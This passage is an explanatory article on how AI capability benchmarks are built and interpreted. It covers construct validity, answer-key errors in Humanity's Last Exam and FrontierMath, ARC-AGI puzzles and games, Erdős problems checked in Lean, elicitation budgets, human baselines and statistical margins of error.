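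If the scores don't fit the theory, the test or the theory may be at fault, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the test first, because methods for checking benchmarks are still immature. Until someone gathers evidence of this kind, the 90% supports the narrower conclusion about recognising answers but doesn't show whether the model reasons.

Low scores need to be interpreted with the same care. In the 2017 Fragile Families Challenge, entrants made 160 submissions predicting how teenagers' lives would turn out, using surveys of more than 4,200 American families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone, the best score for school grades was 0.19. When researchers interviewed some of the families, they found that one child had done better than predicted thanks to people outside the immediate family,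 whom the survey hadn't covered. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude only that such outcomes are hard to predict from the data researchers usually have, not that lives are unpredictable. Anyone who says that a language model can't do something has to rule out similar explanations for its low score.

### What it is to have a capability

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin propose a conditional analysis, in which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". "Tried" is in quotation marks because a model need not want anything. The tester has to decide which instructions, tools and settings amount to a fair try. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) draw on Harding and Sharadin to say that an evaluation should specify exactly which system took the test, including its version and any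 extra training, and the background conditions, such as the tools and computing budget it had.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) makes a similar idea precise. A model M has a capability if

E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ

where m scores the model's reply to a question q under a prompt p, E takes the average over many questions and prompts, and τ is a baseline that the average must clearly exceed. Small changes in wording must not destroy the result. The paper also distinguishes a latent capability, which a better prompt can bring out, from an absent one, which the model could gain only through training. A failure under one prompt can't tell them apart. According to *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), a single wrong answer may also be due to chance in how the model produced its reply, an ambiguous question or a scoring program that misread the answer.

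The tester still has to decide how to combine the answers. Jo and Wilson argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2026) that anyone who reports a plain average has already adopted a theory without saying so. In that theory, every question is equally informative and

φ = θ + ε

where φ is the observed score, θ the true one and ε a random error that averages out to zero. This is reasonable enough for people, but language models make systematic errors that depend on how someone phrases a question. Jo and Wilson therefore add a term, s(x), for the effect of the phrasing x. If the same few people wrote all the questions in the same style, this effect may not average out, however many questions there are.

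One alternative is to list the skills that each question requires. Working out 3 + 4 − 1, for example, takes both addition and subtraction. The method also estimates the chance that a model with the required skills slips and the chance that a model without them guesses right. Jo and Wilson gave seven freely available models eight kinds of task and analysed the same answers under four theories. The models did badly at recommending films. In one analysis, the only available explanation was poor social reasoning. Another analysis also included knowledge of the world as a skill and attributed much of the failure to a lack of it. As a result, the estimates of social reasoning from the same answers were markedly higher.

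Jo and Wilson want evaluators to publish a card with each result. It would state what a higher score means, which skills the tasks involve, what the evaluator held fixed or averaged over, and whether the conclusions still hold under another theory. They acknowledge the opposing view that a benchmark is a quick gauge for engineers and need not be a careful measurement. A rough average is often enough for an engineer choosing between two versions of a model. The card becomes more useful when someone else quotes that average as evidence that models can reason.

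### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well the makers of benchmarks support their claims. They narrowed 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 to 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts recorded what each benchmark's makers claimed it measured, where its items came from, how they were scored and what the makers concluded. Almost every paper had a weakness. The table sets the paper's eight recommendations beside some of its findings.

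| Recommendation | Finding |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | About 22% gave no definition, and 48% of the definitions given were contested |
| Measure that and nothing else | 21% required a structured answer format in at least some items, which can be hard for a model in its own right |
| Choose representative items | 12% used only items that were easy to get, and another 27% did so in part |
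| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | 43% reused items from earlier benchmarks |
| Prepare for contamination | Models did much worse on new questions like those of GSM8K, a popular mathematics test |
| Compare models with statistics | 84% reported no uncertainty estimates or statistical tests |
| Analyse the errors | GSM8K's makers did not |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | 47% offered no evidence of it |

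Test questions that are easy to obtain can mislead in ways that are hard to notice. AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Models have more trouble with large numbers, and a benchmark that borrows AIME questions won't reveal that weakness. The questions may be a poor sample of mathematics even if they are excellent for the students they were meant for.

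Bean and colleagues also examine GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and judge it generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics. They have more doubts about it as a test of "logical reasoning", because its makers say the problems also require reading comprehension. A wrong answer could come from weakness in either skill. They suggest rating how much each problem demands of each skill.

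The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. When two reviewers independently assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The review also leaves out tests that companies released without publishing them at these conferences. But 84% is high enough that a few disagreements between reviewers would not change the conclusion that most of these benchmarks gave readers no way to tell whether a two-point lead was more than luck.

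### Measuring validity from many scores

A researcher with scores from enough models can check some claims about validity by calculation. Two mathematics tests should rank models in much the same way, which psychologists call convergent validity. Their scores should also be more strongly correlated with each other than with scores on a history quiz, which is called discriminant validity. Without discriminant validity, "mathematical ability" might just mean doing well on benchmarks in general.

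Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, looked for such patterns in the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. The usual method assumes that

x = Lf + e

where x is a model's list of scores, f its level on a few hidden factors, L a table of how much each task depends on each factor, and e the error. With this method, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks had in common. It rose with model size, meaning the number of adjustable values in the model. Kearns suspected that earlier researchers who found a general ability in language models had partly been measuring size.

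Kearns's own method, the structured capabilities model, lets model size influence the factors and relates the factors to scores by an S-shaped curve, since no score can exceed 100%. With these changes, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Judging by the tasks that depended most on each, Kearns takes them to be roughly simple counting and parsing, common-sense inference, and tracking things over many steps. He concludes that the general factor was illusory and that taking size into account reveals this.

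Kearns's figures cast doubt on the second half of that conclusion. When he used the curve but left size out, the factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before. The curve therefore seems to have broken up the general factor, with little contribution from size. Kearns also used his method to predict the highest scores on tasks he had held back. It beat an existing method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.637). The thesis shows how to test a claim about capabilities in a way that it could fail, but not yet that these three capabilities are the right ones.

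### Tests made for people

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2026), Sühr, Dorner and colleagues argue against giving language models the tests of reasoning, memory and personality that psychologists have spent a century developing, although reusing those tests would be convenient. They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot had died.

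Their argument depends on how psychologists make a test. They try out questions on a sample of some population, such as English-speaking adults, and keep those whose answers vary with the trait in the way their theory predicts. For each question i, they may assume that

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where Xᵢ is the answer, ξ the person's level of the trait, λᵢ how strongly the answer reflects the trait, αᵢ a constant and εᵢ noise. The psychologists estimate αᵢ and λᵢ from people's answers. If a language model's answers arise in some other way, those values need not hold for it. Before comparing the two groups, a tester has to check for measurement invariance, which means that test takers with the same level of the trait give the same spread of answers, whichever group they belong to.

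Personality tests show what can go wrong. Many of them include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", which people rate from 1 to 5, and the scorer reverses the second rating. A model that answers 4 to everything gets 4 for the first statement and 2 for the second, an average of 3. In one large sample, human averages on the five main traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. The model's score therefore looks like an ordinary person's, although its answers don't depend on the statements. Sühr and colleagues cite earlier work in which some models produced mid-range averages by repeating one answer in this way.

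Freiesleben replies that testers should start from human constructs because readers will interpret the results in those terms. A reader who learns that a model "reasons well" will expect of it roughly what they would expect of a person who reasons well. If the tester means something else by the word, the reader will draw the wrong conclusions. Starting from the human theory keeps the technical meaning close to the ordinary one, and researchers can revise the theory where models differ.

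The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Freiesleben doesn't want to judge a model simply by its score on an IQ test, since the model may have seen the questions in training. Sühr and colleagues accept that a claim about a trait with a clear human counterpart has to fit the network of relations established for people. It isn't enough for a new "intelligence" test to correlate with older tests of the same kind, because they may all be measuring how much computing went into training. The two sides disagree mainly about where to start. Sühr and colleagues would mostly look for new constructs that capture how models differ from one another. That avoids false associations, but a hospital manager would have to learn what each new term means before using the score.

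Either approach needs a population of models to calibrate its tests on, and it isn't clear that one exists. Freiesleben points out that it is much easier to give another hundred tests to a model than to a person. But Sühr and colleagues note that many of the roughly 4,500 models on the public leaderboard that also supplied Kearns's data derive from very few originals. A correlation across them is a little like one across the members of a few large families, and it may not hold for a model trained from scratch next year.

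## Setting tasks that current models fail

A test cannot rank the best models if they all get every item right, even if it measures the right thing. Test makers therefore look for items that current models get wrong. They have found them in specialist knowledge, research-level mathematics, unfamiliar puzzles, and unsolved problems. Some also use tasks that take skilled people hours or days.

### Expert knowledge

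The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, and the company Scale AI asked specialists around the world for questions that the best models could not answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting set of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. Examples include translating Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone and counting the paired tendons that a particular bone supports in a hummingbird (University of Sydney, 2026). Each question has a short answer or a list of options, so a program can mark it, and a quick web search should not turn up the answer.

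Before a specialist could submit a question, the organisers' software tried it on several leading models of 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A question with a written answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through. Human reviewers and the organisers then cut these to 2,500.

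GPT-4o answered about 3% of the final set correctly and o1 less than 10%. The filter made low scores almost inevitable, because a model that has already failed nearly every question can score only where it happens to answer differently the second time. GPT-4o may have known the answers to most of the questions the specialists first thought of, but the organisers discarded those, so its 3% is a poor guide to how much it knew. Phan and colleagues warn that small gains near zero are not strong evidence of progress. The filter also makes comparisons slightly unfair, because it selects questions that the filtering models got wrong, and a model from another company may get different ones wrong.

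The filter also collects mistakes in the answer key. If a specialist submits a question with a wrong answer, a model that answers correctly will appear to fail, and the question will get through. Let w be the share of submitted questions whose keys are wrong, and d the share of sound questions that the models fail. If every question with a wrong key passes, then

share of wrong keys after filtering = w / (w + (1 − w)d)

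Suppose that 5% of 70,000 submissions, or 3,500 questions, had wrong keys. If 13,000 questions passed in all, those 3,500 would make up 27% of them. This share grows as models improve. If the models had failed only 5% of the sound questions, more than half of the questions that passed would have had wrong keys. Careful reviewers could have caught many of the wrong keys, but the organisers did not require them to check an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes.

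FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, later checked the 321 chemistry and biology questions that had no images, using its own search agent and independent specialists. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. Ríos attributes the errors to the rule that models had to fail each question. The Decoder, in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, also cites the few minutes that reviewers spent on each question. In Phan and colleagues' own, lower estimates, experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in a sample from biology, chemistry and health.

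Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions for Alibaba, a Chinese company that develops models. Outside specialists judged each question and answer, several models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the decisions. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and could not settle 689. The faults included missing assumptions and garbled notation as well as wrong answers, so the number of repairs doesn't mean that nearly half the keys were wrong. On the revised set, eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. Part of the gain may have come from using models' answers as evidence, which may have biased some new keys towards answers that models tend to give. But human experts made the final decisions, and such large gains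 on the faulty questions suggest that many correct answers had been marked wrong under the old keys.

By August 2026 the best score in independent tests was 55.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the 2,158 questions without images, according to Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*. Models allowed to use tools such as web search do better. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 57.2% for that model and 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. Part of that advantage may be spurious, because search engines now index copies of the questions, according to Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*. The same leaderboard lists an Anthropic model at 64.7% in April, so the top score with tools hardly rose in five months. Faulty answer keys could be one reason. If 15% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will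 score about 85%, and it could score higher only by giving the same wrong answers.

Even if its answer key had no errors, Humanity's Last Exam would leave out most of what specialists do. Every question has a known answer, and none requires a model to choose a research question, run an experiment or decide which of two conflicting papers to believe. Phan and colleagues say that a high score would show expert performance on closed questions but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research independently.

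### Research-level mathematics

Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, looked for hard problems in mathematics, where a program can check a precise answer. In 2024 it began collecting new problems from mathematicians for its benchmark, FrontierMath. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes several hundred unpublished problems, whose solutions should therefore not be in a model's training data. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate level to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. The model can write and run short programs before it submits an answer.

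The best of the first models tested solved less than 2%, according to Scientific American. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* puts the best score at 24% after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, and at 40.7% for 2025. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) reports that models reached 94% by September 2026. On Tier 4 alone, OpenAI lists 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5.

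Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at MIT in which eight teams, made up of about 40 strong mathematics students and specialists, had four and a half hours to answer 23 FrontierMath questions. OpenAI's o4-mini beat the average team but solved fewer problems than all the teams combined. Four and a half hours is very little time for research-level problems, so the result is weak evidence of what mathematicians can do.

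The o3 score started a dispute because OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them, with solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only around the time of the o3 announcement, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems said they had not known. Epoch apologised for the delay. It said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping some back as a check. Outsiders can't easily verify such a promise. Even without training on the problems, a company can benefit from access to them, for example by seeing which kinds of mathematics its model is weak in or by choosing the version that scores best.

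Anthropic did not commission FrontierMath, but its model later reached 87.8% on the hardest tier, so OpenAI's access to the benchmark can't explain most of the rise in scores since 2024. That access is still a reason for caution about a ten-point lead by OpenAI over a rival.

FrontierMath also turned out to have many wrong answers. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems across the four tiers and removed 12, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly the same. If a third of the answer keys were wrong, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored about 67% on the old version. Some of the rise to 94% therefore comes from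 the corrections, and the earlier scores understated what models could do.

FrontierMath does not require proofs. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that every answer must be an integer or some other definite expression, such as a matrix, because that is easy to mark. It argues that contests with such answers usually need quite different skills from contests that require proofs, and from the work of mathematicians. A model may notice a pattern in small cases, guess that it continues, and submit the right number without proving that the pattern always holds, which a mathematician would have to do.

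### Unfamiliar puzzles

A developer can raise scores on expert questions and mathematics by training a model on more science and more mathematics. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that skill bought this way is not intelligence. A program that has played millions of games of chess may beat someone who learned the rules last month, but the person has learned far more from each game. In outline, Chollet's measure of efficiency in acquiring skills is

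intelligence ≈ difficulty of generalisation / (prior knowledge + experience)

averaged over many tasks. The difficulty of generalisation is how far a task departs from what the system has already met. A system scores well if it masters unfamiliar tasks with little built-in knowledge and little practice.

Chollet's paper introduced a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes all three versions. In the first, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, must work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and then applies it to a new grid. The rules rely only on things nearly everyone knows, such as that objects persist and shapes can be symmetrical. Since every puzzle has its own rule, remembering old puzzles should not help, and a few examples are too few for a program that relies purely on statistics to find patterns.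 Language models that did no extra reasoning at the time of the test did poorly for years. Results improved in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which could work through a problem at length before answering.

ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but combined several rules in each puzzle, so people needed about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small computer games.

| Version | Released | Early result | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
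|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | about 20%, winner of the 2020 competition | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24%, winner of the 2025 competition | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5%, best model at launch | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |

The foundation suspects that some of the progress on the grids came from practice. Computers can easily check solutions to this kind of puzzle, so a developer can have a model generate and solve millions of them, then train it on the correct solutions. The test puzzles are then familiar in kind, even if the model has never seen any of them. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning referred to the standard ARC colours, though the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. This is good evidence that the model had been trained on ARC material, but it doesn't show how much that raised its score.

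For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation set up a studio to make games with no instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours, has a handful of actions, and must find out how the game works and what counts as winning. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols. They rejected levels that random play would win more than once in 10,000 tries, and they tested each game on ten members of the public. 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder and deliberately different in kind, so practice on the public games should help less.

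The score counts actions as a measure of experience. If people typically need h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

A model that needs 20 actions where people need 10 scores (10/20)², or 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a model that matches people on levels 1 to 3 and fails the other two scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

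The foundation states that people can solve 100% of the games. A game qualified if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level, so as many as eight may have failed, and no single person had to finish all the games. The human action count for a level comes only from people who completed it, so a score of 100% represents their efficiency, which is a higher standard than the performance of the average visitor to the testing centre.

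In March 2026 the best model on ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. That spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for Astra when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. With a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns, it scored 99.9%. In a run with that harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that once a leading model works out a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games.

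On Chollet's definition, this is strong evidence about one part of the fraction, the amount of experience a system needs, because Astra needed little experience of each new game. But the score doesn't count the prior knowledge Astra brought from training, which is vastly more than any person's, or the computing it did between moves. The better run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or some $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. People who care mainly about how soon a system copes with something new can reasonably ignore the training, but anyone who accepts Chollet's whole definition has to count it.

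The games also have fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike most of what people have to learn. ARC Prize said at the launch that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI, and repeated this after Astra's result. It is now considering tests of open-ended invention.

### Problems nobody has solved

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a suitably scaled grid does slightly better, with about

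n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs for some constant C. As n grows, log log n grows too, and the exponent sinks towards 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and for almost 80 years most mathematicians believed it.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. The model showed that for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014, so these arrangements have at least n^1.014 pairs. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, and had given it a collection of Erdős's problems to see whether it could contribute to research.

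A model can't answer an open problem by remembering the published solution, because there isn't one. Here, remembering what experts believed would have misled it. Remembering methods still helped, because the proof uses tools from algebraic number theory that specialists already knew but had not applied to this question. Sébastien Bubeck, whose unicorn test of GPT-4 caused much argument and who now works on mathematics at OpenAI, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new" (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*). Much human research also consists of finding new uses for known tools, so his remark limits the claim that the model was original more than the claim that it was capable.

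When a problem has no answer key, someone has to check the solution. For the unit distance problem, outside mathematicians read the proof and wrote a companion paper about it. This is slow, and referees may disagree. First Proof, a project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe in *FrontierMath Erdős*, needed thirty expert referees to mark 39 submissions. Some other tests of open problems avoid the need for referees by asking only for objects that a computer can check, such as a graph with certain properties. But most open problems require a general proof, and no computer can confirm a general statement by checking examples one at a time.

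Adamczewski, of Epoch AI, and Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester who runs a website of Erdős's problems, instead use Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a small program can check each step against fixed rules. They took most of their conjectures, already stated in Lean, from a public library and used software to translate the rest. The model must prove or disprove each conjecture, and a separate program checks that it has not altered the statement, added assumptions or bypassed the checker. A proof that passes is valid, however long or strange it is and whoever wrote it. The remaining risk is that the Lean statement differs from the question Erdős asked, so Bloom reviewed each statement that software had translated.

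A famous solution still doesn't measure a model's ability. Adamczewski and Bloom take up a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao that companies announce successes and keep quiet about failures. OpenAI didn't state in its announcement how many of Erdős's problems the model tried. One solution out of five would be astonishing, while one out of 500 would suggest that the model usually fails. Companies also often leave out the cost and the amount of human help. Since different models attempt different problems, nobody can tell whether a rival model would have solved this one.

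The problems also vary widely in difficulty. Bloom notes that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure and required only simple changes to well-known methods. An earlier group ran a proof-searching system on 353 statements of Erdős problems and settled nine, or about 2.5%. That rate depends on how many forgotten and easy questions were in the collection.

FrontierMath Erdős was designed to give a rate that means more. Bloom chose 68 problems for their interest and difficulty, and each model gets one attempt at each, with the same tools, up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, which is two problems, and the other four models scored zero. This makes it easy to see how far models still have to go, but it barely ranks them. If another model had a 3% chance of solving each problem, it would still have scored zero about one time in eight, since

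(1 − 0.03)^68 ≈ 0.13

A score of zero also doesn't distinguish a model that nearly found a proof from one that made no progress. A model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean because the argument relies on known results that nobody has yet added to Lean's library, so the scores could greatly understate the models' mathematical ability. Once someone publishes a solution, later models can read it, and the problem is no longer open for them.

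### Choosing where to look for difficulty

The more subjects a test covers, the harder its answers are to check. Humanity's Last Exam covers dozens of subjects, but its answer key is the least trustworthy of those used in these tests. Lean can check a proof with almost no doubt about the result, but it can't check answers in history or medicine, or even mathematics that its library can't yet express. ARC-AGI-3 is somewhere between the two. The game itself determines whether the player has won, and coping with something unfamiliar is useful in many jobs, but nobody has shown that success in these games carries over to those jobs.

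The tests also differ in which steps take the most money or work. Expert questions are cheap to run but hard to get right, since checking thousands of answers can take more work than collecting them. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation had to build a game studio and pay people to test the games several times a week, then spend thousands of dollars to run one model. Open problems cost little to collect because mathematicians have already posed them, but the budget for 68 attempts at $300 each is $20,400 per model.

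Epoch AI's Greg Burnham argued in May 2026 that the classic reasoning test is finished. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, test makers now have to give up at least one of four things: text-only questions, short tasks, easy marking, and human experts who outperform the models. The early FrontierMath had all four. FrontierMath Erdős keeps text-only questions and easy marking, but its tasks are not short and there is no assurance that any person can do better than the models.

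A firm that wants to test models on its own work can rarely use Lean, and will usually end up with something like a small version of Humanity's Last Exam. It can collect real cases, such as contracts its lawyers have already reviewed, and keep the hard ones. It is better to have its own staff judge which cases are hard than to keep only those that one of the competing models fails. If the firm does filter with a model, its experts should check the remaining cases before it relies on any scores, starting with those where several models give the same answer and that answer differs from the key.

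## Running the test and ruling out misleading scores

In October 2024 Anthropic reported that a new version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI ran the same model on the same questions 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take three points. It attributed the difference to settings but couldn't find the exact cause, because testers often don't publish their prompts. Most of the developers' GPQA scores that Epoch AI checked were close to its own results, so gaps this large are unusual. Still, the choices every tester has to make can move a score by ten points.

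### Getting the model's best performance

Elicitation is the choice of instructions, tools, number of attempts and amount of computation used to get a model's best performance. A model may work out the right answer but lose the mark because it used the wrong format or ran out of tokens halfway through. Anthropic's engineers found that in coding tests, a brief jump in memory use can make the computer stop a program that would otherwise have passed. METR (2024), which evaluates AI models, advises testers to separate such "spurious" failures, which are easy to fix, from "real" ones with no obvious fix. In practice, testers do this by reading the records of failed runs.

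In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study for the UK's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how the computing budget affects test scores. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than testers usually allow. The table shows how much the average score rose with the larger budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain |
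|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (tasks at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains differed a lot between models. But a low score on Humanity's Last Exam at 64,000 tokens reflects the budget as well as the model. A tester can check for this by plotting the score against the tokens used. If the curve is still rising where the budget ends, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can score with more tokens. Newer models usually made better use of large budgets, so a small fixed budget can hide progress between generations.

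The number of attempts matters too. If a model solves an item with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per run and counted any correct one. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it didn't. Counting any success is reasonable for a proof that Lean can check, because the user can throw away the failures. It is misleading for medical diagnosis, because a patient with five different diagnoses doesn't know which to believe.

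*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three harnesses on GAIA, a set of tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 28 points depending on the harness. That gap excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points. The simplest harness also had different web tools from the other two, which may explain some of the gap. Starace wrongly predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. If two companies each test their own model in their own harness, nobody can tell how much of the difference in scores is due to the models.

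To compare models, a tester should give them the same harness and budget. To show that a model *can't* do something dangerous, the tester should give it the best set-up anyone can find, and even that may not be enough. In *Intelligence Testing*, an interview with the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Schiefer, Bowman was asked how confident he would be that an ability is absent after a team has tried hard to bring it out and failed. He answered, "Not very." The tester can also train the model on examples of the task, but too few may leave a hidden ability hidden, and with too many the model may simply repeat what it was shown. Whatever the method, the tester should tune the set-up on practice items, because choosing the best of several set-ups on the test items themselves inflates the score.

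*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation conditions is only a claim about a testing configuration. Anthropic's 65% and Epoch's 55% were both results for particular testing configurations.

### Testing people on the same items

About a third of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared models with a human baseline, which is people's measured performance on the same items. Few testers describe well the conditions under which people were tested. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined reports on 101 benchmarks for models that answer questions about images. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those said how much time people had.

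A model will look better than it should if it has web search and no time limit while the people in the baseline have no search and earn a fixed fee per question. The fee rewards guessing, because someone who guesses earns more per hour than someone who thinks for ten minutes. Recruitment also matters. Bowman says that on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, perhaps a quarter of the workers try to do the task and another quarter try to scam the employer. Hourly pay with a bonus for correct answers would help. So would a few practice items, because people who know the subject can still lose marks when the answer format is new to them.

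Unequal conditions can also favour people. Specialists may answer only questions in their own field while the model answers all of them, or the tester may pool the answers of a group. At the MIT competition on FrontierMath problems, o4-mini beat the average team but not the teams' pooled answers, so it could defensibly be described as above or below human level, depending on the comparison used.

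Whether people and the model should work under identical conditions depends on the claim being tested. A hospital choosing between doctors and a model should let the doctors use their reference books and consult colleagues, because that is how they work. If the claim is about reasoning without looking things up, the tester should take the tools away from both. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks for the number of people, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. The number of people matters because it affects how uncertain their average score is. If ten specialists' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, their average is uncertain by roughly ten points either way.

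### How much of a gap could be chance

Suppose that on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, model A scores 90% and model B 93%. The standard errors are

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 198) ≈ 0.021 for A

√(0.93 × 0.07 / 198) ≈ 0.018 for B

If the two models had answered independent samples of questions, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.021² + 0.018²) ≈ 0.028

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 5.5 points. B leads by only three points, or six questions, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 points worse than A to 8.5 points better.

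This calculation throws away information, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out, because both models answered the *same* questions. A question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, and the tester can remove that shared difficulty by comparing the models question by question. Only the questions on which they disagree then matter. If B alone is right on c of n questions and A alone on b, the gap is (c − b)/n and its standard error is approximately

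√(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n

Suppose B wins eight such questions and A wins two. The margin of error shrinks to about 3.1 points, so B's lead of 3.0 just misses significance. Even this margin is too small, because the usual formulas understate uncertainty on small benchmarks, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. An exact calculation, which treats the ten disagreements as fair coin tosses, gives an 11% chance of a split at least this uneven. If the models had instead disagreed on 30 questions, with B winning 18 and A winning 12, the margin would be 5.4 points, and pairing would barely have reduced it.

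Press releases seldom include the models' answers to each question. Without them, readers can use a rule of thumb that Wang (2025) drew from millions of recorded answers in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. When each model gets one attempt per question, the standard error of the gap between two models' scores is usually close to that of a single model's score. Here that is 2.1 points, which gives a margin of error of about 4.2 points, so a three-point lead could be due to chance.

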